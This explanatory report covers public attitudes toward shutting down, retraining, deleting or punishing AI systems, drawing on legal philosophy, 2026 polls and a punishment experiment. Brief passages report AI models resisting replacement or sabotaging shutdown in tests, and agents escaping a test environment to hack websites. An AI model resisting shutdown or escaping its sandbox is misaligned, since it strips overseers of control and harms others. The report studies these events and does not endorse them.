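# Why people support shutting down, retraining or deleting AI systems

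## What counts as a harsh measure against an AI system, and why might people want one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to diagnose patients, steer cars and choose what people read, and their errors can deprive people of money, liberty or life. After such an error, people usually look for a person or company to hold responsible, but many also blame the machine. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024), a review of experiments, concluded that people seem to have the same range of negative reactions to machines as to other people, including anger and blame. Researchers have begun more recently to study what people then want done to the machine. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) found very little research on the public's wish to punish AI.

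According to Abbott and Sarch's *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Swiss police took a program called Random Darknet Shopper into custody in 2015. The program, an art project with a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin, had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport online. The authorities later returned it to its creators, along with everything it had bought except the drugs. A seizure like this is easy to reverse, but some of the measures people propose against AI systems are not.

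### Shutdown, retraining and deletion

Most current AI systems get their behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) until the system performs well. Developers store these numbers in files, and the measures differ mainly in what happens to those files.

Shutdown stops a system from running, but somebody can start it again if the files are kept. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A company can also "retire" a model without shutting it down. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

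Retraining changes a system's behaviour through further training, and the modified system stays in use. Engineers can undo it only if they saved the earlier parameters.

Deleting an AI system permanently destroys its trained parameters. Every copy has to be deleted, which is difficult because the software may run in many places and exist in several versions. The developers could train a replacement on the same data, but it would probably not behave identically.

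The difference between shutdown and deletion matters most when a system is dangerous. *On model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights, imagines an AI that the company has to shut down quickly because it has a dangerous capability, such as designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, since outsiders could steal them or an AI could secretly copy them elsewhere.

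A *harsh measure* is the shutdown, forced retraining or deletion of an AI system in response to what it did or might do. Anthropic retires old models because keeping them all available is costly and complex, so those retirements are not harsh measures, even when the technical step is the same.

### Precaution, correction and punishment

People who tell a pollster that an AI system should be shut down could want this as a precaution, a correction or a punishment. Those who want precaution fear powerful AI in general and would stop even systems that have harmed nobody. Those who want correction think that this particular system is faulty and should stay off until somebody fixes it. Those who want punishment think that the system did something wrong and should be penalized for it.

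Legal philosophy gives a fairly sharp test for telling them apart. Abbott and Sarch borrow H.L.A. Hart's definition, on which punishment

- involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant,
- answers an offence against legal rules,
- falls on the actual or supposed offender for that offence,
- comes intentionally from human beings other than the offender, and
- comes from an authority within the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

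Locking up a mentally ill person because he is dangerous and halting all advanced AI as a precaution both fall outside this definition, because neither is a response to an offence. Correction falls outside it because of its intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* describes punishment as intended to be both burdensome and reprobative (expressing disapproval), and an engineer who patches a program normally intends neither.

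Both ordinary speech and research use these terms more loosely. Ungless and colleagues point out that some studies use "punishment" for negative feedback that trains a machine, such as a loss of points or a drain on its power, while others use it for penalties that a court might impose. They also leave open whether the public would regard deletion as punishment, since people may not think that erasing a program harms it. Support for "punishing AI" in one study and support for "shutting AI down" in another are therefore not measures of the same attitude.

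### Six motives and one invented case

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The system gives a low priority to a woman with an unusual kind of heart attack, and she dies in the waiting room. The staff followed the rules, and the developers could not reasonably have foreseen the error. Abbott and Sarch think the case for punishing an AI is strongest in situations like this, where no identifiable person is criminally at fault. When people want someone punished but nobody deserves it, philosophers call the mismatch a retribution gap. The woman's brother demands that the hospital delete the system.

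He may want retribution because he thinks the system did something terrible and deserves to be destroyed, whatever the consequences. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, call this the "just deserts" view and trace it to Immanuel Kant. On this view, punishment is for a past wrong and must above all be proportionate to it. A death calls for severe punishment even if the penalty makes no future patient safer.

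Special deterrence means discouraging the same wrongdoer from doing it again. It suits the triage system badly, because it would work only if the system registered the threat of a penalty and sorted patients more carefully as a result. Abbott and Sarch thought that AI as it was then built would probably not respond to punishment at all. But Anthropic reports that a newer language model, Claude Opus 4, argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement in fictional test scenarios, and turned to "misaligned behaviors" when it had no other option. So the prospect of a shutdown can change what such a model does, though in these tests the change was for the worse. Special deterrence also suits deletion poorly, because a deleted system has no future conduct to improve.

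General deterrence is meant to discourage others from causing similar harm. Deleting one triage system won't deter other triage systems, but it might deter the people who build, own and use them. Abbott and Sarch argue that destroying an AI can deprive those people of the money they would have made from it, and so give them a reason to avoid creating harmful systems.

If the brother wants reform, meaning better behavior from the system, retraining is the obvious measure. Reform gives him only an indirect reason to want deletion, when engineers cannot correct the system and deleting it makes room for a better one. If he wants incapacitation, meaning that the system can do no more harm, shutdown works for as long as it lasts, and deletion also rules out a restart.

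Finally, he may want condemnation, an official statement that his sister was wronged and that her life mattered. Abbott and Sarch assume that this motive reduces to the others, since condemnation either helps to prevent harm or gives offenders their due. But it is useful to treat it separately when describing what people want, because someone who wants condemnation may not need the AI to be deleted. Abbott and Sarch note that a court could in principle convict an AI without punishing it, and the brother might be satisfied with that verdict.

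### The repaired-fault test

Now suppose engineers find the fault and retrain the system, and independent testers confirm that it ranks such patients correctly. The brother still wants it deleted, though some of the reasons he might have had no longer apply.

| Motive | Does it support deletion before the repair? | And after a full repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Yes | Yes, the past wrong is the same |
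| Special deterrence | Hardly, since deletion ends all future conduct | No |
| General deterrence | Yes, as a warning to developers and owners | Yes |
| Reform | Only if retraining cannot fix the system | No |
| Incapacitation | Yes | No |
| Condemnation | Yes | Yes |

Philosophers use the same device on human offenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* asks its reader to sentence a rapist whom illness has since left physically unable to commit another violent crime. Abbott and Sarch imagine a murderer who is too infirm to reoffend and whose punishment will remain completely secret. Secrecy removes general deterrence and public condemnation, so any remaining reason to punish must be retributive. We can add secrecy to the triage case too, and ask whether the brother would still want the repaired system deleted if nobody else would ever know.

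The test works only if people believe the system has been repaired. Someone who suspects that it has other faults, or who does not trust the testers, could still want it deleted purely for protection. A good study therefore also measures how likely participants think another failure is.

### How researchers look for the real motive

Researchers usually study support for harsh measures with vignette experiments, in which participants read a short written case and answer questions about it. The researchers randomly vary one or more details. For example, half the participants might read that engineers repaired the triage system and half that they could not, and everyone then rates how strongly they favour deletion on a scale from 1 to 7. Because each participant gets a version at random, a reliable difference between the group averages can be attributed to the detail that changed. Researchers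 often add questionnaires, for instance on social dominance orientation, a person's preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. They cannot assign such traits at random, so a link between a trait and harsh answers is weaker evidence that the trait causes them.

Carlsmith and colleagues give two reasons to distrust people's own explanations of why they want a punishment. People tend to agree with every justification on a list because they all sound respectable, and they are sometimes unaware of what drove their decision. Supporters of the death penalty, for example, most often say they support it because it deters crime, but their attitudes do not change when they learn that it doesn't.

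Carlsmith and colleagues looked for details of a crime that matter to desert or to deterrence, but not to both. Someone who embezzles to pay for a lavish life deserves more blame than someone who takes the same sum to help exploited workers, but this difference matters only to people who want punishment to match desert. Deterrence calls for a heavier penalty when a crime usually goes undetected, even though the low chance of detection doesn't make the crime more wicked. In their first study, with 336 participants, sentences followed the seriousness of the offence and hardly responded to the chance of detection. In the third, with 351, participants said they strongly preferred deterrence but then gave sentences that seemed to depend only on desert. In *On Justifying Punishment*, Carlsmith (2008) found much the same in a nationally representative sample of 133 people, whose stated justifications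 did not correlate with how retributively they sentenced.

Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, came close to running the repaired-fault test on human offenders. They varied how serious an offence was and how likely the offender was to commit another. Participants gave harsher sentences for more serious offences, but the risk of reoffending did not change the sentences. The samples were small (54 students in one experiment and 83 in the other), but the result fits the later work. When a brain tumour had caused the violence, however, participants wanted to confine the man to prevent future harm and did not assign a punishment based on desert.

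That exception matters for machines because a software fault is more like a tumour than a wicked choice. In the two experiments of *Consider the tumor* (2023), participants punished a criminal less if he had a brain tumour, because they thought he had less free will. News that engineers have found a fault in the triage system could work in the same way. People might come to see the system as a broken device instead of a wrongdoer, and support for deletion would then fall for a reason unrelated to safety. A study can avoid this problem by comparing a version in which engineers find the fault but cannot repair it with one in which they find it and repair it. It also helps to ask more than one question, because evidence of brain dysfunction can make an offender seem both less responsible and more dangerous. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing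 judgments* (2019) suggests that earlier studies may have missed this because they relied on single measures that combine the competing motives.

All of this evidence concerns human offenders. It is good reason to doubt what people say about why they punish, but it does not show that retribution also motivates harsh judgements of AI.

### Agency, experience and moral status

Whether people treat the triage system as a wrongdoer or as a broken device depends partly on what kind of mind they see in it. Psychologists distinguish between attributing agency, the capacity to plan and act, and attributing experience, the capacity to sense and feel. A chess program may seem to have a good deal of agency and no experience, while a newborn baby seems to have a lot of experience and very little agency.

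Two moral roles go with these capacities. A moral agent can do right or wrong and be held responsible for it, like a nurse who falsifies a chart. A moral patient can be wronged. A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, and most adults are both. Bonnefon and colleagues stress that people see machines as having degrees of agency and patiency (their word for the second dimension). They take no position on what machines really are. A study of attitudes doesn't need one, because a brother who sees the triage system as a moral agent can want retribution against it even if he is mistaken.

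A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for their own sake. On most views, a dog has moral status because its pain matters even if no human cares about it. Burning a valuable painting would wrong its owner, but the painting itself has no moral status. If an AI system had moral status, people would need a justification for deleting it that they don't need for deleting a spreadsheet.

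Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have interests. Abbott and Sarch, who assume that AI is not conscious, describe two views. Philippa Foot held that things can go well or badly for a living thing, even a plant, because of its natural functions. One could stretch that idea to a program that needs certain conditions to keep working. Joel Feinberg held that interests require desires and aims, along with some awareness, which would exclude both the plant and the program. Anthropic says it remains uncertain about the moral status of its models.

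## How much public support is there for shutting down or restraining AI?

In the main American polls of 2026, most people wanted more control over AI and a slower pace of development. More than eight in ten wanted a guaranteed way to switch off the most powerful systems, about half favoured a pause in development, and very few wanted development to stop for good. The polls measured support for restraining AI in general as a policy, not how many people would want a particular system, such as the hospital's triage program, punished or destroyed.

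### The off switch

The highest figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It found that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", while 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Nearly as many agreed that Congress should make sure somebody deals with the risk of losing control of AI (84%) and that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it (82%).

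The institute campaigns for regulation and says in *New Polling* (2026) that it "educates policymakers and the public" about what it regards as an urgent need. It recruited respondents from opt-in web panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, and weighted the answers to match the population. However, the institute reports that the polling firm YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results.

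The question's format is probably a bigger problem than the sample. People tend to agree with statements a pollster puts to them, especially when agreeing requires no sacrifice, and the off-switch statement seems to have mentioned no downside.

Two polls with better safeguards still found majorities of about the same size. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Quinnipiac University Poll's question did include a trade-off. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards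 even if that slows development, and 9% were against.

What the 86% in the June survey had in mind is less clear, because the question didn't say how an off switch would work. The AI Policy Institute lists three quite different kinds of control that could count as one:

- control over who gets the specialized computer chips that powerful AI needs,
- control over the model itself, for instance by cutting off customers' access or restricting what it can do, and
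- control over the power supply, network and buildings of the data centres where it runs.

None of these involves deleting anything. People can also want an off switch without wanting anyone to use it, much as train passengers want an emergency brake. The institute asked the question partly because some AI models had sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests. Someone who read about those tests and wanted a working switch would be asking for a precaution, and might be happy for the systems to keep running.

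### "Slow down", "pause" and "stop"

Support is lower for holding AI back than for having control over it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rest were unsure or did not answer.

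CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Respondents wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop completely, CBS News reports in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In a Quinnipiac University Poll the following week, 30% chose to stop and 47% chose to slow down. El Balad's *استطلاع*, an Arabic-language report on the Quinnipiac poll, adds that 14% preferred the present pace and 5% a faster one. The higher support for stopping may partly reflect Quinnipiac's wording, in which companies would stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, which is closer to what other pollsters call a pause.

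Support also varies between polls that ask about a "pause". Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% supported a pause, 31% supported continuing and 22% didn't know. A year earlier, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a pause and 16% opposed one.

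Americans probably didn't grow more relaxed about AI between the two polls, since other polls show no sign of it, but the questions were very different. Verasight asked whether respondents supported a proposal by "some experts" to temporarily pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. Politico's respondents had to turn down AI's benefits to support a pause, because they were choosing between two positions. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24 describes these in *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*: AI is already good enough, so development should pause to reduce the risks, or development should continue because of the significant benefits.

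The AI Policy Institute provides the clearest evidence that support for a ban depends on the alternative, because it asked about two alternatives in one survey. When voters had to choose between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose a ban and 66% chose the standards. The institute interprets the 63% as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition. It found the same pattern for local data centres, using identical wording for the ban both times. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules and 38% when it was data centres with them.

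| Poll | What respondents could support | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI, with no regulation as the alternative | 63% |
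| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times, September 2026 | Calling a slowdown a good thing | 55% |
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze, September 2026 | A pause, with continued development as the alternative | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stopping until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI, with mandatory standards as the alternative | 21% |

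These polls differ in sample, date and wording, so the exact order of their results means little. But the results vary so widely that someone could cite one of these polls to claim either that "most Americans want AI stopped" or that hardly any do.

### Other countries

Support for pausing AI development is similar in the United States and several other countries. Public First put the same choice, to pause or continue, to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in the United Kingdom, while between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted development to continue, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

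All six are rich Western countries. A wider Gallup survey found that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. This is compatible with support for a pause, because people can like the AI they already have and still not want companies to build something much more powerful. Politico's pause option was worded in roughly those terms.

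### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change opinion?

Much of the September polling followed a run of alarming news. In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) also mentions agents from major companies breaching the websites of other businesses, research institutions and government agencies. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

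Many respondents had heard at least the last of these stories. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown. The Straits Times gives no similar figure for the break-in at Hugging Face.

The best evidence on whether the break-in turned people against AI comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked the same question before and after it. In late September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, which the poll describes as "little changed" since March. Opinion had already been getting worse by March, when the poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI.

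Opposition to new local data centres rose from 65% to 72% over the same months, according to *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, a Korean report by 최. The September sample was 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. But the report links local opposition to electricity prices and lost jobs, so the rise is poor evidence of a reaction to rogue agents.

In repeated Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI had a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. A change of three points could easily be chance in samples of this size. The August poll also came after OpenAI's admission, so comparing the two months can't isolate the effect of the break-in. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center ran a more careful series, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with about 1,300 adults in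 each of two rounds, but the second round ended on 19 July, too early to capture much of the reaction.

Comparing results from different pollsters is even riskier. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and in September AP-NORC found 64%. But 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly". Opinion could therefore have shifted in either direction between the two polls, despite the similar totals.

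The wish to slow AI down is older than any of these incidents. In a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The incidents may have made people's worries more specific. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October 2026, in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 33% for human extinction. Without an earlier figure for hacking, this is only a guess.

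### Party and age

Democrats and Republicans mostly agree that humans should control AI, but they disagree more about whether it is developing too fast. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans wanted the off switch. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties put a high priority on human control, but 76% of Democrats and only 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, Donald Trump's 2024 voters were almost evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. Voters on the other side favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

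One likely reason is that a slowdown could make it harder to compete with other countries, while an off switch wouldn't obviously do so. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries like China highly important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Almost half of Trump's voters told Public First that the United States shouldn't fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

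The partisan gap may also be fairly new. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a five-point gap, compared with 22 points in AP-NORC's poll. Trump has since dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", and some Republicans may have followed him. But the two pollsters asked different questions, and CBS News found in September that views didn't closely follow party or age.

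The results for age conflict. In the AI Policy Institute survey, younger voters were the least worried. Among those aged 18 to 34, 74% wanted the off switch. In the same group, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov also found that adults under 45 were somewhat more content with the pace of AI development than older people. But Pointer reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 said AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. The October poll by ABC News and its partners found that 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

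The summer's news can't fully explain this, because Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that in December 2025 young voters were already more likely than the oldest to favour a slower pace. The way the polls recruited people might explain it, since both polls in which young people look calmer used opt-in panels, while the other three used random samples. Young people who sign up for online surveys could well be fonder of technology than most people their age, but none of these polls tested that.

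### Retraining, deletion and motive

These polls cover rules for companies, the pace of development and control over powerful systems. None includes a question about whether a developer should retrain or delete a particular AI system that did harm. A person's views on those broader issues don't determine whether they would want the triage system deleted or think deleting it is pointless.

The polls also reveal little about motive. Most of the stricter options came with a condition: a ban until research proves the systems safe, a stop until somebody can evaluate them, or a pause until better regulations are in place. These conditions fit precaution better than retribution. But the pollsters wrote them and gave respondents no chance to say that an AI deserved to be stopped, so we can't conclude that respondents lacked retributive feelings.

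Some evidence suggests that people distrust humans more than machines. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many supporters of an off switch may therefore want it mainly as a check on those companies.

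The Hugging Face break-in would have made a good test case. A pollster could have asked people whether OpenAI should shut down, retrain or delete the system behind those agents. The pollster could then have asked whether they would still want it deleted after a successful repair, as in the repaired-fault test.

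## Do people want the AI itself punished, and for what purpose?

In a large American experiment, most participants wanted at least some punishment for a machine that had broken the law, although relatively few believed that punishing it would deter it. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked directly about punishment, which the 2026 pollsters did not do. But participants rated how much punishment the machine should receive and did not choose between measures, so the results concern punishing machines in general, not support for shutdown, retraining or deletion.

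### Twelve versions of an offence

The researchers recruited 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about one offence, in either medicine or war, committed by an AI program, a robot or a human. The wrongdoer was described as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the twelve combinations.

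Participants then used four-point scales, from 0 to 3, to rate how responsible the wrongdoer was, how much punishment it should get and how aware it was of what it had done.

| Average rating (0 to 3) | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants gave robots and AI programs without bodies about the same punishment, though they thought the robots very slightly less aware and less responsible. This finding is useful for cases like the hospital's triage system, which is only software.

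Participants wanted more punishment for a wrongdoer that acted alone than for a supervised one, whether it was a human or a machine. But autonomy explained only about 1% of the variation in their answers.

The comparison between machines and humans is imperfect because only the participants who judged a machine first answered several questions about what punishing machines could achieve. Thinking about whether a robot can be deterred could have made some people less punitive, or it could have given them the idea of punishing a robot. The gap was a whole point on a four-point scale, which is probably too large for these questions to explain entirely.

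Lima and colleagues repeated the study with 244 people who matched the population demographically, and got similar results. This makes it less likely that the main findings are peculiar to Mechanical Turk users. However, a sample of that size could easily miss an effect as small as that of autonomy.

### The average hides a split

Few participants wanted a moderate punishment for machines, although the average answer was 1.42. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average, was 1.28. It would have been only 1.12 if answers had been spread evenly over the four options, so they were concentrated at the ends of the scale.

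The published averages and standard deviations limit how many people could have chosen each of the four options, assuming the options were scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. About 70% of participants must have chosen one of the two extremes for the machine. Between 32% and 43% wanted no punishment, and between 27% and 37% wanted the maximum. For a human wrongdoer, no more than about 7% wanted no punishment, and more than half wanted the maximum.

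Much of the gap in punishment between machines and humans comes from people who won't punish a machine at all. Among participants who wanted any punishment, the average was between 2.1 and 2.5 for machines and between 2.4 and 2.6 for humans. People who accept punishing a machine seem to want it punished almost as much as a human.

Somewhere between 28% and 37% of participants thought the machine was at all aware of its offence, but at least 57% wanted it punished to some degree. So at least a fifth of participants wanted to punish a machine they considered completely unaware. A court would have trouble doing this, because criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, such as an intention to do harm or at least knowledge of the danger.

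### Punishing the makers as well

Participants also judged the people and companies around the machine, including its manufacturer and supervisor. They held all of these parties responsible, and wanted all of them punished, to a similar degree.

Legal scholars who oppose holding AI liable worry that doing so would shield the humans behind it. There was little sign of this in the experiment. When the machine was fully autonomous, participants assigned less punishment to the supervisor, which makes sense because there was less to supervise. But they assigned more to all the others, including the manufacturer and the machine itself.

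The format made it easy to punish everyone, though. Participants rated each party separately, so a harsh rating for the machine didn't limit how harshly they could rate the manufacturer. A prosecutor with a limited budget or a victim who can afford only one lawsuit has to choose whom to pursue. Lima and colleagues leave open whether people would still want to punish the AI once its manufacturer had been punished.

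### Beliefs about retribution, deterrence and reform

Before reading the case, participants who would judge a machine said whether punishing an automated agent would fulfil three functions of legal punishment. They answered on a five-point scale, here from -2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. The researchers then compared these beliefs with how much punishment the same people later chose.

| Purpose | Average belief that punishment would achieve it | Correlation with punishment wanted |
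|---|---|---|
| Retribution | -0.89 | .28 |
| Deterring the machine from future offences | -0.75 | .34 |
| Reform | +0.55 | -.02 |

The correlation (r) runs from -1 to +1. A positive value means people who score higher on one question tend to score higher on the other, and a value near 0 means the answers have little or no straight-line relationship.

In the first two rows, participants on average denied that punishment would serve retribution or deterrence, but the more they believed it would, the more they tended to want punishment. These findings are compatible because a correlation depends on how participants differ from one another, not on their average. For example, suppose five people rate deterrence at -2, -2, -1, 0 and +1 and want punishments of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Their average belief is -0.8, and only one of them thinks that deterrence works, but the correlation is strongly positive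 because those with less doubt generally want more punishment.

The real correlation was much weaker than in this example. Participants whose belief in deterrence was one standard deviation (1.22 points) higher wanted about 0.44 points more punishment on average (the correlation of .34 times the standard deviation of punishment, 1.28). That is less than half the gap between machines and humans. About 12% of the variation in punishment goes along with belief in deterrence (the correlation squared), and about 8% with belief in retribution. These shares can't simply be added, because many people who believed in one probably believed in the other.

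A straight line fitted to the data predicts that someone certain that punishment would deter the machine would choose about 2.4, the same as the average for a human wrongdoer. Someone certain that it would not deter the machine would still choose about 1.0. Belief in deterring the machine therefore leaves a good deal of the punishment unexplained.

### Does anyone punish a machine to reform it?

Reform was the only purpose participants thought punishment could achieve, but this doesn't show that they wanted punishment for that reason. Ungless and colleagues do cite the experiment as evidence that people see punishing AI as mainly reformative, and Lima and colleagues, who ran it, suggest that reform may be the "crucial component" of the wish to punish.

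The correlation of -.02 is evidence that people don't punish machines to reform them, since those who believed more strongly that machines can reform should then have punished more. Participants seem to have believed that machines can learn from their mistakes, but people can believe that about a spam filter without wanting it punished. The correlation could also be near zero because two groups cancelled each other out. Some participants might see punishment as a training signal, while others might think a machine that can learn needs retraining instead of punishment.

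The same result suggests that the correlations with deterrence and retribution don't come mainly from some people choosing high numbers whatever the question. That habit can make unrelated answers correlate, but it would have affected the answers about reform too.

### Why these beliefs may not be motives

The questions were about what punishment would achieve, not what people want it to achieve. The brother of the woman who died in the waiting room might want the triage system to suffer while knowing that it can't. He would then deny that punishing it serves retribution, even though his motive is retributive. So scores for retribution could be low even when there is a lot of retributive feeling.

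The correlations also don't show that belief in deterrence causes people to punish. Someone who sees the machine as rather like a person might think both that it can be deterred and that it should be punished. Participants who had just said that punishment works may also have felt obliged to be consistent when they reached the case. But because the questions about the purposes of punishment came first, participants can't have answered them to justify a punishment they had already chosen.

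Lima and colleagues also consider whether their study design produced the conflict between wanting punishment and doubting that it works. They reply that a wish to seem consistent would have reduced the conflict. This seems right, but the questions about purposes were abstract, whereas the case described a particular harm. People who are sceptical about punishing robots in general may react differently when they read about a victim.

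The researchers suggest that if belief in deterrence does increase the wish to punish, then telling people that punishment cannot deter a machine should reduce that wish. An experiment could test this fairly easily. But the information may have little effect, since supporters of the death penalty don't change their minds when told that it doesn't deter crime.

The study's age is another reason for caution. It came out a year before ChatGPT, and most participants had probably never talked with a machine that could apologize, make excuses or object to being replaced. People today may find it easier to believe that an AI would respond to a threat. If so, and if this belief affects how much people want to punish an AI, 1.42 may be too low for today's systems.

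### Purposes that the experiment did not cover

Special deterrence, retribution and reform all concern the wrongdoer itself, but people also punish for other reasons. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have wanted general deterrence, since punishing an AI could teach humans that an action is wrong. They did not measure this motive or ask about incapacitation.

Participants who doubted that machines could be deterred tended to have a weaker wish to punish them. This is a hint that most participants did not mean incapacitation by punishment, because people who think nothing will deter a dangerous machine have more reason to want it stopped. It is only a hint, since someone who wants a machine switched off for safety may not think of that as punishment.

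General deterrence is harder to assess. It would explain why people punish a machine they think is unaware and can't be deterred, since the punishment is meant to deter others. But participants who wanted to deter the manufacturer could punish the manufacturer directly, and they did. They would have had no need to punish the machine too, unless they thought losing it would hurt the manufacturer more.

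### The case for punishing AI anyway

Abbott and Sarch have worked out the arguments for general deterrence and condemnation in the most detail. They are lawyers asking what the state should do, so their article is not evidence of what the public wants. But they give respectable reasons someone might have for punishing a machine without believing it has a mind.

They start from an objection by Peter Asaro, who writes on the ethics of robots. Asaro argues that deterrence makes sense only if others can see that they resemble the one who was punished and face similar choices. Abbott and Sarch answer with their point about the people behind the machine, which they borrow from an older dispute about insanity. Jeremy Bentham had argued against punishing insane offenders because they can't be deterred, and H.L.A. Hart answered that punishing them might still make sane people more law-abiding. (Hart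 agreed that there were other reasons not to do it.)

The argument is weakest in the cases where the two authors want to use it. In one of their examples, a university uses an AI to buy class materials for new students. The program learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material. It has the material delivered to student housing, and students die. The developers had taken reasonable care and could not have foreseen this. It is hard to say what the threat of losing the program would have made the developers do differently, except be more cautious about everything or not build it.

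Condemnation doesn't depend on anyone changing their behaviour. Some theorists also argue for it because they think people may lose respect for the law if it ignores a widespread view that machines are blameworthy. The experiment by Lima and colleagues gives this some support, because many participants wanted machines punished. But a large minority didn't, and convicting a machine might make the law look ridiculous to them.

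Abbott and Sarch raise three objections to punishing AI for the sake of condemnation. They argue that punishing an AI because people demand it comes close to mob justice, and that popular demand doesn't make a punishment just. People who are cruel to machines might also become crueler to each other. And a criminal trial would suggest that the AI is an actor comparable to a human, which could encourage people to trust it too much or to demand rights for it.

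They take concerns about rights seriously. A court can convict only a legal person, such as a company, and after companies gained that status, American courts gradually gave them more rights, including rights to political speech and religious belief. The same could happen with AI, even if legislators at first gave it only duties. Punishing an AI system would also harm innocent people who own it or rely on it. In the triage case, these would include patients whom the program might have sorted correctly.

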